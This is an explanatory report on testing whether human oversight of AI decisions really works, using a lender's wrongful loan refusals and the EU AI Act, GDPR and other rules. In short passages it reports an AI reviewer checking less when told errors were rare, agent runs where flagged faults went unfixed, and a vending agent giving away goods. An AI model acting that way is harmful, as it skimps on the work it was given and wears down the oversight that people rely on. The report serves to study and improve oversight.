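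The lender should therefore plant files with something missing, such as three months of accounts, as well as files with a wrong number. The pooled result also suggests that a second overseer is most useful when the two overseers tend to miss different things. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling several reviewers' objections could produce many of them.

Reviewers can cheat by learning to recognise the fake files or warning each other about them, and a manager who wants a good score can plant easy ones. The lender should have someone outside the team write the fake files, replace them regularly and make sure no planted refusal results in a letter to a real person.

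Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how they behave. People are less likely to spot rare errors, so planting them regularly may keep reviewers alert, while a test held in one announced week a year will mostly measure how reviewers perform that week. The error rate an AI reviewer expects can affect how much it checks, too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts, 30 per cent of which contained errors. When the researchers told it the rate was 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer checks per draft than when they told it the true rate, although nine checks were enough to catch every planted error.

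Handover needs a different test. The lender could switch off the model for an afternoon without warning and see whether the underwriters can still decide applications correctly and on time.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead people to accept wrong advice, as the lender's reviewer did, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Experiments often measure only the first kind of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, reports this limitation.

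Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Real products may be wrong less often, and radiologists may come to trust them differently, so these figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

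*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each completed six programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A lender would therefore learn very little about whether its oversight works by asking reviewers how confident they are.

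The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish participants who fixed the defect from those who missed it either. Those who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Software that scores reviewers by how much they type and move the mouse could easily penalise the careful ones.

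Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to spread planted errors through the year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Asking for written reasons only from reviewers who object could therefore add to their bias toward accepting the AI's suggestions.

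Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found none all used experts doing familiar work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

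Expertise and a real stake in the result probably help, but the mammogram experiment shows that they are not always enough. The lender can't work out its reviewers' hit rate from published averages, so it will have to test them.

### When the AI does better alone

Getting a person and an AI to perform better together than either does alone is harder than detecting errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

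Later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which a model modestly improved doctors' performance, and work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, which makes synergy harder in one respect because the person has to add something to a stronger system.

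If a model does better alone than with a reviewer, the reviewer's overrides are turning some applicants' correct decisions into wrong ones. The lender might then reasonably limit overrides to the kinds of cases where its reviewers outperform the model. It would still need someone to be accountable for the results, but that person would not have to check every file.

### Review overload

A lender that refuses 1,000 people a week might employ three reviewers who each have 35 hours a week to read files. That gives them about six minutes per file. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the lender needs 250 hours of review a week but has only 105, which is enough for 420 files. If a faster model doubles the number of refusals, the reviewers have about three minutes per file.

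Suppose 50 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors in six minutes and 80 per cent in fifteen.

| What the reviewers do | Wrong refusals among the files they read | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 for six minutes | 50 | 15 |
| Read 420 random files for fifteen minutes | 21 | About 17 |
| Read the 420 most doubtful files for fifteen minutes | 40, if the lender picks them well | 32 |

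These rates are invented, and the lender would have to measure its own by planting errors. But they show that reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing less than half. The third option leaves 580 refusals unchecked, and the lender should record that.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. AI agents are likely to make overload worse. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents.

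The length of a shift matters too. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time to keep their performance from declining, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The lender could compare hit rates early and late in the day before setting its own limit.

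### Measures from records and escalations

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice problems. The lender has to use its audit trail and escalation records to learn whether a problem reaches someone who can fix it and whether anyone can be held accountable for it. People can game all of these measures, particularly if their bonuses depend on them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
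|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Minutes from opening a file to deciding, with confirmations and overrides kept apart | Leave files open during a coffee break | Compare it with hit rates on planted errors |
| Missed escalations | Share of a random sample of unescalated files that should have gone up | Narrow the triggers so that fewer files qualify | Have an outsider judge the risk as well as the rule |
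| Needless escalations | Share of escalated files that the sender could properly have settled | Discourage people from raising doubts | Always report it beside missed escalations |
| Time to a decision by someone with authority | Time from the first recorded doubt to a decision by a person who could change the result | Start the clock late, or stop it with a holding reply | Fix both points in advance and include cases still open |
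| Reconstruction and tracing | Share of a random sample in which an outsider can establish what happened and who must answer for it | Choose tidy files, or name a junior employee in every one | Let the outsider draw the sample and check what power the named person had |

An average review time can hide how little time reviewers spend on the files that matter most. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that some employers gave successful job candidates a proper human review while a manager rubber-stamped the rejections of low scorers. The lender should therefore report review times and hit rates separately for approvals and refusals.

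Missed escalations can be estimated by having an expert read a sample of the files that reviewers did not escalate. If reviewers escalate 100 of 1,000 refusals, the expert could read 90 of the other 900. Finding three that should have been escalated would suggest about 30 missed escalations, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 84. Needless escalations are easier to find but easy to overcount, because an escalation that changes nothing is not necessarily a mistake. Under the lender's cost threshold, a refusal with a 90 per cent chance of being right is worth escalating, even though nine out of ten such escalations will change nothing.

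Measured escalation time can depend heavily on when the clock starts. News of the Medicare portal breach took 92 days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office, but only eight of those days came after the agency's cybersecurity team found the email. An agency that measured only its own part would have reported eight days.

Once someone has decided a case, the lender should also check that they fixed the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by systems of several AI agents. In 72 per cent, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Something flagged a deviation in 31 per cent, but no response removed the fault. The lack of fixes is partly expected because the sample included only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fixed the fault would probably have succeeded. Still, counting flags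 would have made oversight in those runs look better than it was.

Testing whether people can reconstruct a decision comes closest to measuring accountability. Solozobov separates this from whether the decision was right, so a lender can run the test without knowing which of its decisions were right. It could give an outsider 50 randomly chosen refused loan applications and no help from the staff who handled them. Suppose the outsider can establish what happened in 45 cases, but can identify both someone who has to explain the decision and a body that can question them in only 30 of those. The other 15 of the 45 have an accountability gap despite their good records.

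The outsider should also check whether two people each believed the other was responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring system, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each assume the other was responsible.

Override rates do have one good use here. Solozobov suggests watching them and decision times for sudden changes, which may mean the records no longer reflect how people really decide. If overrides fall from 5 to 1 per cent in a month, someone should find out whether the model improved, the reviewers gave up, or a manager complained about delays.

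### Checklists and tests

A regulator checking whether a company's oversight works has the same problem but less access. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect such testing to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told overseers about automation bias. An auditor can complete it quickly, but the lender could pass every item while relying on reviewer B.

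An experiment would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and would measure whether they catch errors and override them correctly. Running it requires people who know how to conduct such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after a model update or a change of staff. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test.

Some requirements are hard to test by any method. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an expert may have no agreed answer to mark a reviewer against. The AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system, but researchers have no settled way to measure that awareness, and someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and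 a company could claim in hindsight that whatever it did was the best possible option. Small businesses without a compliance department would find the uncertainty hardest to manage.

It would be better to require tests wherever mistakes do serious harm, and to repeat them after any major change to the model or the workload, than to add an experiment only when a checklist gives an unclear result, as they suggest. Their approach would miss reviewer B, whose checklist is clear. Planting errors is cheaper than running a separate study, because reviewers meet them during ordinary work. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for auditing AI systems, already lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to set target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances when they plan their tests.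 The lender should set targets and tolerances for its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates, and write them down before the first planted file goes out, because once it has seen the results it will be tempted to call them good enough.

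## What the law requires of records, overseers and incident reports

The lender could start planting errors now to test its reviewers, but regulators mostly require less. The European Union's AI Act will require lenders that use AI for credit scoring to keep logs, appoint competent overseers and report serious incidents, but not to measure how many wrong refusals their reviewers catch. Most of these duties do not start until December 2027.

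Suppose the lender and its supplier both operate in the EU. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" because it developed the scoring model, and the lender is the "deployer" because it uses the model.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide to the EU's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says these include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those that detect fraud. A self-employed person is a natural person, so the electrician's application is probably covered. An application from a limited company might not be, even if the electrician owned it.

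The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply to credit assessment, employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The hospital's software for reading head scans would probably fall into this later group.

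Under the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender's current model could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Moving the threshold from 600 to 620 would probably not count as a significant design change. Retraining the model on self-employed borrowers might, which gives the supplier a perverse incentive not to retrain it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

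The duties below therefore assume that the supplier sells the lender a new system after December 2027.

### Which records the Act requires

The supplier must build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. It sets no minimum for credit scoring, so the lender's logs could apparently comply without naming the reviewer.

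Each company must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. RGPD's *Article 19* sets out the supplier's duty, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 26, which sets out the lender's. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the lender may have no automatic log of the score. Six months is also short, because the lender refused the electrician on 3 November and the log could be gone before a complaint in June. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

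| Record | Who holds it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data | Supplier | Technical documentation, kept for ten years and available to authorities |
| Known limits of the model | Supplier writes them, lender receives them | Instructions for use, including performance for particular groups where appropriate |
| Automatic log of scores | Whichever company controls it | At least six months |
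| Assessment of the effect on applicants' rights | Lender | Completed before first use, with the results sent to the authority |
| Reviewers' training and authority | Lender | Competent overseers, but no set form of record |
| Reviewer's reason for confirming a refusal | Lender, if it keeps one | No express requirement |
| Committee's reason for choosing 620 | Lender, if it keeps one | No express requirement |

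The last two rows contain much of what an investigator would need to judge the electrician's refusal. The supplier's records would help with the rest, but these articles give the electrician no right to read the technical documentation.

The rights assessment required by Article 27 could be more useful than the logs. The lender has to describe the groups its system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system and how it will handle complaints. It must update the assessment if any of this changes. Doing this honestly might have led somebody to ask what happens to applicants with uneven incomes, and to ask again when the committee raised the threshold. But the lender may rely on an assessment the supplier has already carried out, and it can describe its reviewers without testing them.

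### Competence and authority

The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

The lender then has to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would struggle to show that its reviewer met that standard, because the reviewer could not reverse a refusal. The manager had the authority to do so but never saw the electrician's application, so citing the manager would not help.

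IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that an organisation chart is not enough to prove human oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, their authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A lender that followed this sensible advice would have fixed several of the faults in its process, but it could still produce all of this evidence for a reviewer who catches only 5 out of 50 wrong decisions.

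The Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, so a regulator could ask for test results, but it sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance before selling the systems, without an outside inspector. National authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

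### When a wrong refusal becomes a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives three deadlines, which run from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries
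- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that, under draft guidance, the reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. This would prevent a repeat of the unread message in Services Australia's inbox, at least where the deployer notices that the provider has not answered.

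In practice, Article 73's duties for lenders' systems probably start in December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the article itself, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply to credit scoring until then.

The electrician's refusal would almost certainly not need a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a loan refused because of a wrong credit score to illustrate how an AI system can cause harm indirectly. But the result must also be one of the harms in the Act's definition, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft would limit reports of rights breaches to significant ones on a large scale, for example a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Even if a model underrated every self-employed applicant,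 that might not need reporting, because occupation is not usually a protected characteristic.

A high bar for reporting makes sense, because an authority that received every disputed refusal would have no time to read them. But small errors then go unreported, so the lender needs its own way to collect them and notice a pattern.

The draft guidance also excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users", which could shift blame to reviewers. A supplier might argue that the reviewer, not the model, caused a harmful refusal, and that the supplier therefore had nothing to report. That argument should fail where the reviewer merely accepted the model's score, because Article 14 treats over-reliance as foreseeable.

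After an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. This rule protects the material an outsider would need to replay the decision, provided someone recognises the incident before that material is routinely deleted.

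### The organisation stays accountable

The lender must still meet its own legal obligations after it names an overseer. The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the duty to assign overseers does not affect a deployer's other legal obligations.

Under the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which for the loan decision is the lender. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data-protection principles and for being able to show that it does. An employee who reviews files acts on the lender's behalf and did not choose the purpose, the model or the six-minute limit, so the lender remains the controller even if it appoints that employee as overseer. The lender may discipline a careless reviewer, but it still has to answer to the regulator,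 which can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the electrician could argue that the lender's refusal was solely automated even though the reviewer confirmed it.

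Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthen the electrician's position. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A supplier that calculates scores may therefore have duties of its own. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, so the supplier could no longer avoid scrutiny just by calling its training data secret.

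These rules already apply, and they give the electrician a clearer forum than the AI Act's logging duties do. They also come somewhat closer to requiring proof that review is real, because a regulator can ask the lender to show that its reviewers influence decisions. However, the GDPR does not prescribe a test of how well they do it.

### Providers, deployers and AI agents

The AI Act's division of duties works reasonably well when one company sells a fixed model and another uses it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act implicitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that each company has a distinct role. AI agents strain all three assumptions.

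One example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run. The first trial lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A provider that had tested it only in Anthropic's offices would have misjudged the risk at the Journal.

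Agents are not automatically high-risk either, since that usually depends on their intended use. If the lender buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to assess loan applications, it has changed the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The lender then takes on the duties of design, documentation and logging, though it may barely understand how the agent works.

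The original developer has to help by sharing documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the lender responsible for all the duties with little of the information it needs to meet them.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. In the chain of four firms that lost the electrician's winter accounts, the lender could make such an agreement with the document firm but not with the extraction firm, because it didn't know that firm was involved. If agents choose their subcontractors while they work, there may be no time for a written agreement.

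The firms may answer to different authorities. Since the amendment, the EU's AI Office alone oversees many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include some systems from financial institutions. One authority could be investigating the lender while another has the power to question a firm further down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to complicate enforcement in this way and to widen the gap between what developers and their customers know.

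### State laws for frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws with stricter reporting or auditing rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. These laws mainly address catastrophic risks. They would not apply to an ordinary lender or its supplier, and a wrongly refused loan is not an incident under any of them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and the law protects whistleblowers.

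New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

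These deadlines probably would not have applied to the Medicare portal breach, which OpenAI took 29 days to report after documenting it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to California officials, who did not run the portal.

California and New York mainly require companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's audits could provide better evidence that these frameworks work, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a weak one.

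The EU has a related voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how signatories should assign four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Those responsible must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which addresses the danger of making someone responsible without the means to do the job. But this rule still concerns who should check, and a developer could assign all four roles to capable people who miss the same fault.

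### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has taken a voluntary approach. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that build or use AI agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, divide responsibilities among everyone involved, including outside vendors, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

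For the loan chain, this would mean deciding in advance which firm must notice missing pages and who can approve a refusal. That works better for agents than asking afterwards whether a company was a provider or a deployer.

The framework also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, because people tire of alerts and come to trust agents too much. Nothing in the AI Act's articles on logs and overseers comes as close to asking for proof that oversight works. But organisations face no penalty for ignoring the advice. Singapore's other laws still apply to harm an agent causes, and a company that skipped the audits might find its conduct harder to justify.

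### Named senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime focuses on people rather than technology. It has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve a firm's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

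If the lender were a British bank, a regulator could start with the senior manager responsible for credit risk, without first working out whether the reviewer, the committee or the supplier contributed most. The manager would have to explain why reviewers had six minutes per file and what the bank had asked about the training data. The test of whether the manager took reasonable steps offers some protection against scapegoating.

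In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier building the system. The case shows that senior managers can be held accountable for outsourced work, though the personal penalty came five years after the failure.

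The evidence that the regime has changed conduct more widely is encouraging but weak. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, found that banks took the regime seriously but that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Neither study measured whether the regime had reduced misconduct. A better test would compare banks with insurers, which joined the regime more than two years later, while allowing for the many other rules that changed after the financial crisis.

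The regime gives a manager a personal reason to find out whether reviewers catch errors, though it does not require the manager to prove that they do. If thousands of wrong refusals came to light, a manager who had tested the reviewers, seen poor results and given them more time would have a much better defence than one who could produce only a job description.
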